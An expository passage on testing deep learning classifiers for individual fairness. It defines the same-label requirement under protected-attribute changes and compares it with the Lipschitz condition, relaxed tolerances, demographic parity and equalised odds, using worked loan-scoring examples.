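# Individual fairness as a test for deep learning classifiers: the same label when only protected attributes change

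## What a classifier sees, and where the requirement came from

Individual fairness is a family of conditions on how an automated system treats one person compared with another, rather than on group averages. Researchers who test neural networks usually mean one strict condition, the same-label requirement, under which two valid inputs that differ only in protected attributes, such as sex or race, must receive the same label. A lender's model meets this requirement if changing only the race or sex on an application never changes the decision.

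Neural networks especially need checking because they can learn discrimination from their training data without anyone intending it, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*. This discrimination is also harder to spot than in conventional software, because interpreting how a network works is still an open problem.

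### From a row of attributes to a label

A classifier is a function that takes what somebody knows about a case and returns a guess about what they do not know. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) gives the example of a bank that knows an applicant's income and credit history and wants to know whether the applicant will repay. The guess is the label, here "lend" or "refuse". Many classifiers first compute a score, a single number such as the estimated probability of repayment, and then compare it with a threshold. The losses from each kind of error determine where the threshold should be. A bank that loses far more when a borrower defaults than when it turns away a good customer should set the threshold above one half.

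To produce the score, machine learning fits a formula to past cases whose outcome the bank already knows. A lookup table with the share of past applicants who repaid for every possible combination of attributes would be impractical, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of attributes and most of them never appear in the data.

A deep neural network is one such formula, built from layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes it through an activation function. A common activation function, ReLU, returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Training adjusts the weights until the network's labels fit the known cases well.

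A small invented network shows the mechanics. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in *Fairness Testing*, describe a loan program whose inputs include income, savings, the requested amount and race, with race simplified to "green" or "purple". Code green as 0 and purple as 1, and count money in tens of thousands of dollars. A green applicant who earns $40,000, has $10,000 saved and asks for $20,000 becomes the row (4, 1, 2, 0). Let the network have one hidden layer, that is, one layer between input and output, with two neurons called "capacity" and "strain":

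- capacity = ReLU(0.5 × income + savings − loan)
- strain = ReLU(loan − 0.5 × income + 0.6 × race)
- score = sigmoid(capacity − strain), where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1

With savings and loan held fixed and a threshold of 0.7, four applicants fare as follows.

| Income | Race code | Capacity | Strain | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | lend |
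| $40,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | refuse |
| $60,000 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | lend |
| $60,000 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | lend |

At $40,000, changing only the race code changes the decision from a loan to a refusal. If the bank had set its threshold at 0.5, both applicants would have got the loan despite their different scores, and the pair would have met the same-label requirement, which concerns only labels. At $60,000, the weighted sum inside "strain" is negative for either race code, so ReLU returns zero and race has no effect on the score.

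Logistic regression applies the sigmoid to a single weighted sum, so a given change in the race code shifts that sum by the same amount for every applicant, unless the model includes interaction terms. In a neural network, the size of the shift depends on everything else in the row. It can be zero for one applicant and not for the next, so checking a few applicants and finding no effect is weak evidence about the rest.

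The networks in this literature are larger than the toy example but still small. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) uses six-layer networks for all its classification tasks. *FairQuant* (2024) uses mostly networks from earlier work, where the largest had 200 hidden neurons, plus newly trained ones with up to 10,000.

### Protected attributes and the usual datasets

In a classifier's arithmetic, race is a number like any other. People decide before the test which attributes count as protected (many papers say "sensitive"), and Zhang and colleagues note that the choice depends on the application. Galhotra and colleagues add that treating inputs differently is not always a fault. A program for recognising cats, for example, ought to treat cats and dogs differently. The tester has to name the characteristics that should make no difference, and all the other inputs are non-protected attributes.

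Most experiments use a few public datasets about people. In the Census Income data, for instance, Zhang and colleagues represent each person as a row of 13 numbers. The ninth is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, the twelfth gives weekly working hours, and the last is a code for native country. To test whether the label for a man depends on his sex, one changes the ninth number to 0, leaves the other twelve alone and runs the network again.

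| Dataset | What the label predicts | Records | Attributes often treated as protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income (also called Adult) | whether a person earns more than $50,000 | 32,561 | sex, race, age |
| German Credit | whether a borrower is a good or bad credit risk | 1,000 | age, sex |
| Bank Marketing | whether a client will take up a bank's marketing offer | about 45,000 | age |
| COMPAS | whether a defendant will reoffend | 6,172 | race |

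The last column leaves out some variation between papers. On Census Income, the experiments in *FairQuant* treat only sex as protected, while those in *Correct-By-Construction* treat both race and sex as protected. Two papers can therefore use the same data but test different requirements.

In *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) counted the datasets used in 558 articles on algorithmic fairness from 2014 to mid-2021. Census Income was used most often, with 118 uses, followed by COMPAS with 81 and German Credit with 35. Bank Marketing had 19. They examined the top three more closely and found serious problems with all three. Census Income comes from a US survey of March 1994. German Credit covers loans that a bank in southern Germany granted between 1973 and 1975. COMPAS describes defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a commercial risk-assessment tool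 of the same name scored in 2013 and 2014.

The datasets have other problems besides their age. Predicting income from census answers has little practical use, and both accuracy and fairness results on Census Income change with the arbitrary $50,000 threshold. The COMPAS labels record whether police arrested someone again, not whether that person committed another crime, and local policing practice affects who is arrested. Label errors of this kind affect the same-label test less than they affect measures of accuracy, because the test doesn't use the true outcome, but they still affect what the network learned.

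German Credit has a more direct problem, a column that does not mean what its name suggests. The column stores sex and marital status as a single code, and one value covers single men together with women who are married, separated or divorced. Fabris and colleagues conclude that nobody can recover the applicants' sex from the data. Galhotra and colleagues knew that the column mixed the two attributes and called it gender for short. In 2025 *Correct-By-Construction* still listed gender among the protected attributes for this dataset. If changing the code changes the label, this shows that the network depends on the code, but not that it gives a woman and an otherwise identical man different labels. More generally, Fabris and colleagues advise scepticism towards sweeping real-world claims based on these three datasets, which supply much of the evidence about neural networks.

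### From paired applicants to altered inputs

Changing one characteristic while holding the others fixed is an old way to look for discrimination. In a paired audit, two testers with matching qualifications but of different races, for example, approach the same landlord or estate agent, and researchers compare how each fares. In audits of employers, matched testers apply for real job openings. Oh and Yinger (2015), in *What Have We Learned From Paired Testing in Housing Markets?*, trace the housing version to a civil rights committee in East Manhattan, whose testers visited 27 property firms in November 1953 and March 1954. A Black tester asked about flats of a certain type, and after that tester left, a white tester made an identical request. The committee found discrimination at 22 of the 27 firms.

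Large national studies followed in the United States from 1977. In the 2012 round, the share of cases in which agents showed more homes to the white buyer was 9 percentage points higher than the share in which they showed more to the equally qualified Black buyer.

The method's weakness is that no two people are identical. Researchers can assign both testers the same income and household on paper, but they cannot assign race at random, so a trait that nobody matched might explain a difference in treatment. Heckman and Siegelman argued in 1993 that such traits could seriously bias the results, in an unknown direction. Yinger replied the same year that this was unlikely, and the disagreement continues. E-mail audits avoid the problem by attaching names to messages at random, but they record only a landlord's first response.

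With software, a tester can match cases exactly by submitting the same row twice with one entry changed, so every other recorded attribute stays the same. The best-known early account of individual fairness in computer science took a more ambitious approach instead of starting from this observation.

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues began *Fairness Through Awareness* (preprint 2011, published 2012) from a newspaper report about online advertising. A tracking network sorted website visitors into 66 market segments, and Capital One used the segments to decide which credit card to show each visitor. The paper's principle is that people who are similar with respect to a particular task should be treated similarly. Applying it requires a task-specific measure of distance between any two people. A classifier in this framework assigns each person a probability for each outcome, and the probabilities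 for two people may differ by no more than the distance between them, a limit mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition. Within that limit, a company may pursue its own interests.

Whether a classifier meets this requirement then depends on the distance measure. Dwork and colleagues wanted the measure to be public and open to revision, and imagined that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. They said that obtaining one was among the hardest parts of their framework, and expected any measure in use to be society's best current approximation. In the loan example, somebody would have to decide how far an applicant with $40,000 of income and $10,000 of savings is from one with $45,000 of income and no savings, and do the same for every other pair.

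Galhotra and colleagues removed the need for an expert to decide how similar two people are. Under their definition, software is fair with respect to a characteristic if changing that characteristic never changes the output, whatever the rest of the input. Their tool, Themis, generates the inputs and makes the comparisons automatically. It compares each input only with an altered copy that has the same non-protected attributes, so no one has to judge how similar the two are.

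The test also works without the true label, because a mismatch between the two outputs is a failure whichever of them is right. Fairness measures based on error rates need an "oracle", the software testers' word for whatever supplies the correct answer to a test case. A good oracle is hard to find in lending, because a bank that turns an applicant down never learns whether that applicant would have repaid. For the same-label test, a tester needs a list of the attributes with their permitted values and some way to run the program. This made the test easy to automate, which is probably a large part of why software engineers adopted it.

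The tradeoff is that the test Galhotra and colleagues proposed covers fewer pairs of people. The principle of Dwork and colleagues applies to any two similar people, including a green and a purple applicant whose incomes differ by a dollar. The test does not cover that pair, because the applicants differ in income as well as race.

Other groups soon looked for faster ways to find failures. *Automated Directed Fairness Testing* (Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay, 2018) presented Aequitas, a tool that concentrates its search around failures it has already found. A team at IBM published another search method in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* (Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues, 2018). They used nearly the same definition, that individual discrimination exists when two people who differ only in protected attributes get different decisions.

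According to Zhang and colleagues, these early tools suited logistic regression, decision trees and other traditional models, but did far worse on deep networks. Their own method, first presented in 2020, was built for deep networks and used the network's internal weights to direct the search. The 2021 paper extended it from tables to text. Later work has also tried to prove fairness mathematically. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) lists one such verification tool, Fairify, among its predecessors and introduces PyFair, which combines testing with verification.

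## The same-label requirement stated exactly

Themis, Aequitas and the later tools all search for one kind of failure, and a little notation is enough to define it. Split each input into p, the protected attributes, and n, the non-protected ones, so that an applicant becomes (p, n). Let C(p, n) be the label that the classifier C returns. The same-label requirement is then:

C(p, n) = C(p′, n) whenever (p, n) and (p′, n) are both valid inputs.

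Two valid inputs (p, n) and (p′, n) with different labels form a violating pair. An input that belongs to at least one violating pair is a discriminatory instance. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* calls the pair an "unfairness witness", and *Verifying Individual Fairness in Machine Learning Models* by John, Vijaykeerthy and Saha (2020) calls it an "individual bias instance". A classifier fails if the valid inputs contain even one violating pair.

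If any version of n belongs to a violating pair, every version does. Suppose race has five codes, and a network approves an applicant under four of them and refuses the same applicant under the fifth. Each approved version forms a violating pair with the refused one, so all five are discriminatory instances. An applicant can therefore be a discriminatory instance and still get the loan.

The requirement depends on which inputs count as "valid". *Concolic Testing* lists the usual rules: numbers stay within their bounds, categories take only permitted values, and where a category occupies several 0/1 columns, exactly one holds a 1. Without such rules, a search can return descriptions of people who could not exist.

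The requirement is harder to apply when a non-protected column depends on a protected one. Census Income has a non-protected column for family relationship, whose values include "husband" and "wife". Changing only the sex of a married man produces a female "husband", which hardly ever occurs in data from 1994. Declaring that row invalid leaves husbands with no counterpart, so the requirement no longer protects them, but allowing it means testing the network on unrealistic people. For some of its programs, *Fairness Invariants* (2026) flips the protected attribute and also updates the non-protected attributes that depend on it. The resulting pairs are more realistic, but they no longer differ only in protected attributes, and somebody has to decide which columns depend on sex.

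### A loan score and the band where its label flips

Take a lender that computes

score = 0.04 × income + 0.3 × sex − 0.02 × debt − 2,

with money in thousands of dollars and sex coded 0 or 1, and approves anyone who scores zero or above. For applicants with $10,000 of debt, the results are as follows.

| Income | Score, sex 0 | Score, sex 1 | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $45,000 | −0.4 | −0.1 | refuse, refuse |
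| $50,000 | −0.2 | 0.1 | refuse, approve |
| $55,000 | 0 | 0.3 | approve, approve |
| $60,000 | 0.2 | 0.5 | approve, approve |

At $50,000 the label flips, so the lender fails the requirement. To find everyone for whom it flips, let b = 0.04 × income − 0.02 × debt − 2, which is the score of an applicant coded 0. The same applicant coded 1 scores b + 0.3. The labels differ exactly when b is below zero and b + 0.3 is not, which means −0.3 ≤ b < 0. Putting the formula for b back in and multiplying by 25 gives

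42.5 ≤ income − 0.5 × debt < 50.

For an applicant with $10,000 of debt, the band runs from $47,500 up to, but not including, $55,000. Its width of $7,500 is the weight on sex divided by the weight on income (0.3 / 0.04 = 7.5, in thousands of dollars). Being coded 1 helps an applicant as much as $7,500 more income or $15,000 less debt. Every applicant coded 1 has this advantage, but it changes the decision only inside the band.

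In a neural network, changing the protected attribute shifts the score by an amount that varies from row to row, but the label still flips only when the scores before and after the change fall on opposite sides of the decision boundary. An input whose score is far from the boundary can be a discriminatory instance only if the change shifts that score a long way.

A test that compares labels does not detect the shift in score outside the band. At $60,000 the score moves from 0.2 to 0.5 and the label stays the same. This is harmless if the lender uses only the label. If the lender also uses the score to set interest rates or to rank applicants for a limited number of loans, the applicant coded 0 is worse off.

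One remedy is to compare scores and allow a difference of at most δ, as John and colleagues do for models that predict a number. In the example the difference is always 0.3, so the lender fails for every applicant if the limit is 0.2 and passes for every applicant if it is 0.4, including those whose loan depends on their sex. With any limit above zero, comparing scores can miss a small change in score that changes the label. A lender that uses both scores and labels needs to check both.

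Comparing two scores at a time can also hide how widely treatment varies. Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, hold n fixed, run the network for every combination of protected values and count how many clearly separate groups the scores fall into. For one Census Income network with 90 combinations, their tool HyFair found inputs with as many as 19 groups. With two labels, the same-label test records only whether an input violates the requirement, so it can't show whether the scores fell into 19 groups or two.

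### Several protected attributes and more than two labels

When several attributes are protected, p is a list, and p ≠ p′ means that at least one entry differs. A test for sex and race together therefore includes pairs that differ in sex alone, race alone, or both. Galhotra and colleagues prove that adding an attribute to the list cannot reduce the share of inputs that are discriminatory instances, because the new test still includes every pair from the old one.

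A joint test can catch applicants whom separate tests miss. Suppose that, for some n, a network refuses only the applicant with sex 1 and race 1. The applicant with sex 0 and race 0 gets the loan and keeps it if only sex or only race changes, but loses it if both change. This applicant is a discriminatory instance only in the joint test.

To judge the whole classifier, though, it is enough to test each protected attribute separately if every combination of protected values is valid. Changing one attribute at a time leads from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and if the label differs at the end, it must have changed at one of the steps. A classifier that passes for sex and for race separately therefore passes for both together. The argument can fail if the intermediate combination is invalid.

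With more than two labels, a network usually computes one score per label and returns the label with the highest score. Any difference between labels still violates the requirement. If a model sorts defendants into low, medium and high risk, a change from low to medium counts as much as a change from low to high. Where this seems too crude, Galhotra and colleagues suggest that a domain expert define a distance between outputs and a threshold above which a difference matters.

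### Reading an attribute without using it

A deterministic classifier, one that always gives the same input the same label, meets the requirement if and only if its label can be computed from the non-protected attributes alone. In symbols, there is a function g such that C(p, n) = g(n) for every valid input (p, n).

If such a g exists, then C(p, n) = g(n) = C(p′, n), and the requirement holds. Conversely, suppose the requirement holds. For each n that occurs in a valid input, we can pick any p₀ for which (p₀, n) is valid and define g(n) as C(p₀, n). For every other valid p, the requirement gives C(p, n) = C(p₀, n) = g(n), so the choice of p₀ doesn't matter.

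A network can take sex as an input and still pass, because the test depends on the labels the network outputs, not on which columns it receives. *Concolic Testing* set every weight leaving the protected inputs to zero so that the resulting networks were certain to be fair. This is sufficient but not necessary, since the effects of non-zero weights can cancel out, or can change scores without ever changing a label.

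Computer security has the same condition under the name noninterference, as Teuber and Beckert (2023) point out in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*. There, p is a secret such as a password, and noninterference means that the secret never affects what an outsider can observe. Their example is the German government's software for calculating the tax that employers deduct from wages. It takes an employee's religious affiliation as an input because it also calculates church tax, and a programming error might let religion affect the wage tax too. The program has 35 inputs, 21 of which can be any integer, so nobody could try every combination. Teuber and Beckert ran an automated information-flow analysis on the versions from 2015 to 2023 and showed that religion has no influence on the wage tax. The church tax does depend on religion, as it should, so a tester has to say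 which output the requirement applies to.

The proof also shows that any classifier will pass if we replace everyone's protected attributes with the same fixed values before running it. In the loan example, everyone in the band would get a loan if the lender scored all applicants with sex coded as 1, and everyone in the band would be refused if it used 0. Both policies meet the requirement, so it gives no reason to prefer one over the other. Other columns can still reveal information about a protected attribute after it is fixed or deleted.

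### From similar people to identical ones

The same-label requirement is a special case of the Lipschitz condition that Dwork and colleagues proposed. Write Mx for the probabilities that their classifier M gives person x. For every two people x and y, the condition is then

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

Here d is the distance between the two people and D is the distance between their distributions. One choice for D is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. If the only outcomes are approval and refusal, this is the difference in the chance of approval. If one person is approved with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.6, their distributions are 0.1 apart, so the condition holds for them if d(x, y) is at least 0.1.

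If d is zero for any two inputs that differ only in protected attributes, the distance between their distributions must also be zero, so the distributions are identical. A deterministic classifier puts all the probability on one label, so it must give both inputs the same label, which is the same-label requirement. Under the strict mathematical definition, a metric never puts two different points at distance zero. Dwork and colleagues allow it in a footnote, where they require only that d is never negative, is the same in both directions and is zero between a person and themselves.

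For all other pairs, d is 1. Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the Lipschitz condition holds for these pairs for any classifier. With this choice of d, a deterministic classifier satisfies the condition exactly when it meets the same-label requirement.

The same-label requirement does not protect people who are similar but not identical. For example, a lender could meet it by approving everyone whose income in dollars is an even number and refusing everyone else.

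Keeping more of the original condition is difficult, partly because somebody has to supply the distances. Procaccia and de Raaij (2026), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, lecture notes from a Harvard course, point out that it is unclear which features the distance should include and what closeness means for some of them. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, propose asking experts about only a small sample of pairs. They show that such a sample can support a guarantee about average treatment across many overlapping sets of pairs, but it cannot guarantee the Lipschitz condition for every pair.

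Deterministic classifiers, which always give the same input the same label, face another obstacle. In *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) prove that no such classifier that uses both labels can satisfy the condition when d is a true metric and the inputs form a convex set, meaning that every point on the line between two valid inputs is also valid. Multiplying all the distances by a large constant does not help. The label must change somewhere on the line between two inputs with different labels, and inputs on either side of that change can be arbitrarily close together while their outputs differ by 1.

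A randomised classifier avoids the problem by gradually raising the chance of approval as income rises, which is why the framework of Dwork and colleagues uses probabilities. The drawback, as Wu and colleagues note, is that someone who applies twice may get different answers. The same-label requirement instead avoids the problem by setting the distance between two people to 1 if they differ in any non-protected attribute and to 0 otherwise.

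### Allowing small differences

The relaxed same-label requirement brings back some of the similar pairs. The tester chooses a tolerance εⱼ for each non-protected attribute j, and the requirement becomes:

A classifier C meets the requirement if C(p, n) = C(p′, n′) for every two valid inputs whose protected attributes differ (p ≠ p′) and whose non-protected attributes nⱼ and n′ⱼ differ by at most εⱼ for every j.

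In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) use this version alongside the strict one, reasoning that two people can be similar despite, for example, a gap of a few years in age. John and colleagues have a more general scheme, with a separate threshold for each group of attributes. It reduces to the strict requirement when the threshold is zero for all non-protected attributes and infinite for the protected ones.

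A classifier that ignores the protected attribute can still violate the relaxed requirement. Without its term for sex, the loan score is exactly zero for an applicant coded 1 with $55,000 of income and $10,000 of debt, who gets the loan. It is −0.02 for an applicant coded 0 with the same debt and $54,500 of income, who does not. If the relaxed requirement allows incomes to differ by up to $1,000, these two applicants are a violating pair, although neither decision depended on sex.

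If we take an applicant who earns $20,000 and repeatedly raise the income by $1,000 while switching the sex code, each step stays within the tolerance and so must keep the label. After 100 steps the income is $120,000, and the label must still be the one the applicant had at $20,000. A classifier can therefore meet the relaxed requirement here only by ignoring income. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, state that counterexamples are inevitable whenever the decision boundary depends on a continuous attribute.

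Zhao and colleagues adopt a remedy from Athavale and colleagues. They count a violation only if the classifier's confidence in at least one of the two labels exceeds a threshold κ. For a classifier with two labels, confidence is the probability it gives to the label it chose. Suppose the lender converts its score into a probability with the sigmoid function, and that income and debt may each differ by up to $1,000. Without the term for sex, the score can then change by at most 0.04 + 0.02 = 0.06. Setting κ to 0.52 excludes every score within about 0.08 of zero, so no violations remain.

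The same remedy can also let the original lender pass the test. With the weight of 0.3 on sex restored, the score can change by at most 0.36. Setting κ to 0.59 excludes every score within about 0.364 of zero, so the lender passes, even though sex still decides the outcome for everyone in that band. Zhao and colleagues defend the threshold by noting that real decision processes often set low-confidence outputs aside. That is a good defence if a loan officer reviews those cases, but if the lender acts on every label, the test leaves out the applicants whose loans depend on their sex.

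### Checking one applicant and checking all of them

The strict requirement is easy to check for a single applicant by keeping n fixed, running the classifier once for each valid p and comparing the labels. This takes two runs if the only protected attribute is a binary sex code, and 90 for the Census Income network that Akash and colleagues studied. *Certifying the Fairness of KNN in the Presence of Dataset Bias* (2023) points out that with a tolerance, the set of similar inputs is often large and sometimes infinite, so trying each one no longer works.

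The test checks only whether the two labels match, so a tester can use invented applicants, who have no true outcome, and generate as many as computing time allows.

Because the test does not use true labels, agreement is not evidence of accuracy. Two applicants who receive the same wrong label pass, and so does a lender that refuses everyone. When one applicant is approved and the other refused, the test does not show which label to correct, because that depends on whether the applicants would repay.

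Checking every possible applicant is much harder. In the loan example, with income in whole thousands up to $200,000 and debt in whole thousands up to $100,000, there are 201 × 101 = 20,301 combinations, and a computer could test them all for both sexes almost instantly. But with 12 non-protected attributes of ten values each, there are a trillion combinations, which would take about 12 days to test at a million per second. With 20 such attributes, it would take about three million years. One violating pair proves that a classifier fails, but even a large sample with no violations doesn't rule them out among the untested combinations.

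John and colleagues distinguish between local and global properties. Much of the earlier work on proving properties of machine-learning models dealt with local ones, such as whether small changes to a particular image can alter its label. The same-label requirement is global because it covers every valid input, so those methods do not carry over directly. For linear scores like the lender's, John and colleagues give an exact procedure for checking the requirement, although its running time can grow exponentially in the worst case. For polynomial scores of degree two or more, they show that checking it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. For arbitrary programs, no algorithm can always give the right answer.

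*Fairify* (Biswas, 2022) attributes the difficulty for neural networks to the combination of the global check and non-linear neurons. In the loan example, a single inequality described every applicant whose label flips, because the shift was 0.3 for all of them. In a ReLU network, the formula for the shift depends on which neurons are active, and each added neuron can double the number of possible patterns of active neurons.

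## How it differs from demographic parity and equalised odds

Demographic parity and equalised odds, the best-known alternatives to the same-label requirement, compare how often members of each group receive a label rather than comparing pairs of inputs. A tester can therefore check them from a record of past decisions, without running the model on altered inputs. Neither kind of condition implies the other. A lender can meet the same-label requirement and fail both group measures, or pass both even though changing any applicant's race would reverse the decision.

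### Rates within each group

Let A be the protected attribute, Y the true outcome (1 for an applicant who would repay) and Ŷ the classifier's label (1 for a loan). With two groups, demographic parity is

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1).

The vertical bar means "among", so the left side is the share of group 0 that gets a loan. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds instead:

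Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for both y = 0 and y = 1.

For y = 1, the two sides are the groups' true positive rates, the proportion of people who get a loan among those who would repay it. For y = 0, they are the false positive rates, the proportion who get a loan among those who would default. Requiring only equal true positive rates gives a weaker condition, which Hardt and colleagues call equal opportunity.

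"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" raises two objections to demographic parity. First, a lender can satisfy it by approving qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as it approves the same percentage of each group. This can happen without ill intent if the lender has little data on one group. Second, demographic parity rules out perfect prediction whenever the groups repay at different rates. If 50 of 100 green applicants and 40 of 100 purple applicants would repay, a lender that approved exactly those people would violate demographic parity. Equalised odds always allows perfect prediction, because both groups then have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero.

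The two group measures are rarely compatible with each other. If r is the share of a group that would repay, then

approval rate = true positive rate × r + false positive rate × (1 − r).

Under equalised odds, the groups have the same true and false positive rates, so their approval rates differ by (true positive rate − false positive rate) × (difference in repayment rates). This is zero only if the groups repay equally often, or if people who would repay and people who would default are equally likely to get a loan.

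### A race-blind lender that fails both group measures

Suppose a lender computes a credit score without using race and approves everyone who scores 60 or more. The results for 100 green and 100 purple applicants are as follows.

| | Green | Purple |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 50 | 40 |
| Would repay and get a loan | 45 | 24 |
| Would default | 50 | 60 |
| Would default and get a loan | 15 | 6 |
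| Approval rate | 60% | 30% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 10% |

The lender meets the same-label requirement because changing only an applicant's race does not change the decision. It fails demographic parity by 30 percentage points and equalised odds on both error rates. Such gaps can arise when the score uses proxies, which are non-protected attributes that carry information about race.

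The difference in repayment explains only part of the gap, since perfect prediction would have left a gap of just 10 points. Applicants who would repay have a 90% chance of a loan if they are green and a 60% chance if they are purple. The same-label test cannot detect this difference because it doesn't take into account who would repay or how many people of each race apply.

Galhotra and colleagues measure group discrimination as the difference between the highest and lowest group approval rates. They prove that if every possible input counts equally, this difference never exceeds the violation rate, the share of inputs that are discriminatory instances. Under that condition, a classifier with no discriminatory instances has no gap in approval rates.

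With two races, each combination of non-protected attributes occurs once as green and once as purple. Only combinations whose label changes with race can create a gap in approval rates, so if no label changes, the gap is zero. If 12% of combinations are approved for a loan only as green and 5% only as purple, the gap is 7 points and the violation rate is 17%.

Real applicants are not spread evenly over all combinations of attribute values. In an example from Galhotra and colleagues, older people have higher incomes and larger savings on average, so a program that considers only income and savings approves them more often. The same model could have a large gap in approval rates in one city and none in another, depending on who applies. It would get the same result on the same-label test in both cities, provided the tester uses the same set of valid inputs.

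### Biases that cancel out

A lender can also pass the group measures while deciding loans by race. Galhotra and colleagues describe a loan program that favours one race in one pair of otherwise identical applications and the other race in another pair. The two biases cancel out in the approval rates.

For example, suppose half the applicants of each race rent their homes and half own them, and the lender approves only green renters and purple homeowners. The lender approves 50% of each race, so demographic parity holds. But changing the race on any application changes the decision, so the violation rate is 100%.

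Equalised odds can miss this too. Suppose each race has 50 renters and 50 homeowners, and 40 people in each of these groups would repay. The classifier then gives loans to 40 of the 80 people of each race who would repay and 10 of the 20 who would default, so both races have false positive and false negative rates of 50%.

Comparing smaller groups would expose the problem, because all green renters are approved and all purple renters are rejected. But a tester would have to think of splitting the applicants by home ownership. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, notes that testing every possible subgroup scales poorly because there are so many combinations. If everyone in a subgroup had identical non-protected attributes, comparing approval rates by race within a subgroup would be the same as running the same-label test on a deterministic classifier.

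In another example from Galhotra and colleagues, the program approves loans for a random 30% of purple applicants and for the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. Demographic parity holds, yet the green applicant with the most savings is certain to get a loan and would have only a 30% chance if they were purple. Because the program picks purple applicants at random, a tester would need to compare approval probabilities rather than a single pair of labels.

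Equalised odds would probably reveal this difference. If half of each group would repay, including 27 of the 30 green applicants with the most savings, the green true positive rate is 27/50, or 54%, and the green false positive rate is 3/50, or 6%. For purple applicants, both rates are about 30%. Unlike demographic parity, equalised odds is sensitive to careless selection within a group. Dwork and colleagues describe a malicious version, in which a company selects unqualified members of a group to justify rejecting the group later.

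### Separate thresholds for separate groups

The race-blind lender could equalise its error rates by lowering the threshold for purple applicants from 60 to 50. Suppose 24 purple applicants score at least 50 but less than 60, and 12 of them would repay. The lender now approves 36 of the 40 purple applicants who would repay (90%) and 18 of the 60 who would default (30%). These rates are the same as for green applicants, so equalised odds holds. Demographic parity still fails, because the lender approves 60% of green applicants and 54% of purple applicants.

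The lender now violates the same-label requirement. A green applicant who scores 55 gets no loan, while a purple applicant with identical non-protected attributes, and therefore the same score, gets one. The same happens at any score between the two thresholds.

Separate thresholds do not always have this effect. The lender in the earlier example added 0.3 to the score of anyone whose sex was coded 1. If it also raised the threshold for those applicants by 0.3, the two adjustments would cancel and the lender would meet the requirement. The test therefore needs to cover the whole decision process, including the thresholds, rather than the score alone.

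Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* that if a finished model's predictions vary with group membership, the smallest adjustment that removes this dependence must use group membership. Some people with identical features and predictions then get different results because of their group.

The argument depends on the lender keeping its model and changing the predictions as little as possible. A lender could also meet both demographic parity and the same-label requirement by refusing everyone, or by building a new model without the attributes that produce the gap. The two kinds of fairness are therefore compatible with each other, but meeting both can conflict with accuracy. *On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (2024) gives conditions under which the most accurate predictor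 with demographic parity also satisfies a Lipschitz condition. When it doesn't, allowing some disparity between the groups can sometimes restore compatibility.

Equalised odds usually requires more than one threshold per group because moving a threshold changes the true and false positive rates together. If the score predicts repayment better for one group than another, there may be no useful way to match both rates with one threshold per group. Hardt and colleagues use two thresholds for each group. The lender approves everyone above the upper threshold, refuses everyone below the lower one and approves those in between with a fixed probability. Equal opportunity needs only one threshold per group because only one rate has to match.

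They compared these policies on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, covering four racial groups. A person counted as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account during the following 18 to 24 months. They assumed a lender that makes money on people with less than an 18% chance of default, and calculated how much of the maximum possible profit the lender would keep under each policy.

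| Policy | Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | one threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | one threshold per group, equal true positive rates | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | two thresholds per group, with a lottery between them | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | one threshold per group, equal approval rates | 69.8% |

Only the race-blind policy would meet the same-label requirement, and only if the score does not depend on race. Under that policy, Black people who would not default had a much harder time qualifying than others who would not default. Under demographic parity, they had an easier time. The profit figures are better for ranking the policies by cost than for measuring how much each one costs. Hardt and colleagues chose default on any account as the outcome partly because it makes the policies easier to tell apart, and the 18% chance of default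 on any account corresponds to only about a 2% chance of default on a new loan.

The lottery creates its own differences between individuals. *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which white applicants with credit scores of 25 and 49.5 both have a 50% chance of a loan, although the first is 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, although they are only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one who scores 25. Some Black applicants have a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant has.

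Small and colleagues replace the steps with curves, so that the chance of a loan rises gradually with the score and similar people in the same group get similar chances. The difference between groups remains, because the researchers regard people with different protected attributes as too different to count as similar. Under the same-label requirement, however, people who differ only in protected attributes do count as similar and must get the same label.

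### When similar treatment guarantees similar rates

Dwork and colleagues used the earthmover distance to work out how far apart two groups' approval rates can be when a classifier treats similar people similarly. This distance measures how much one group would have to change to look like the other. For two groups of equal size, it is the smallest average distance within pairs that we can get by matching each green applicant with a purple one.

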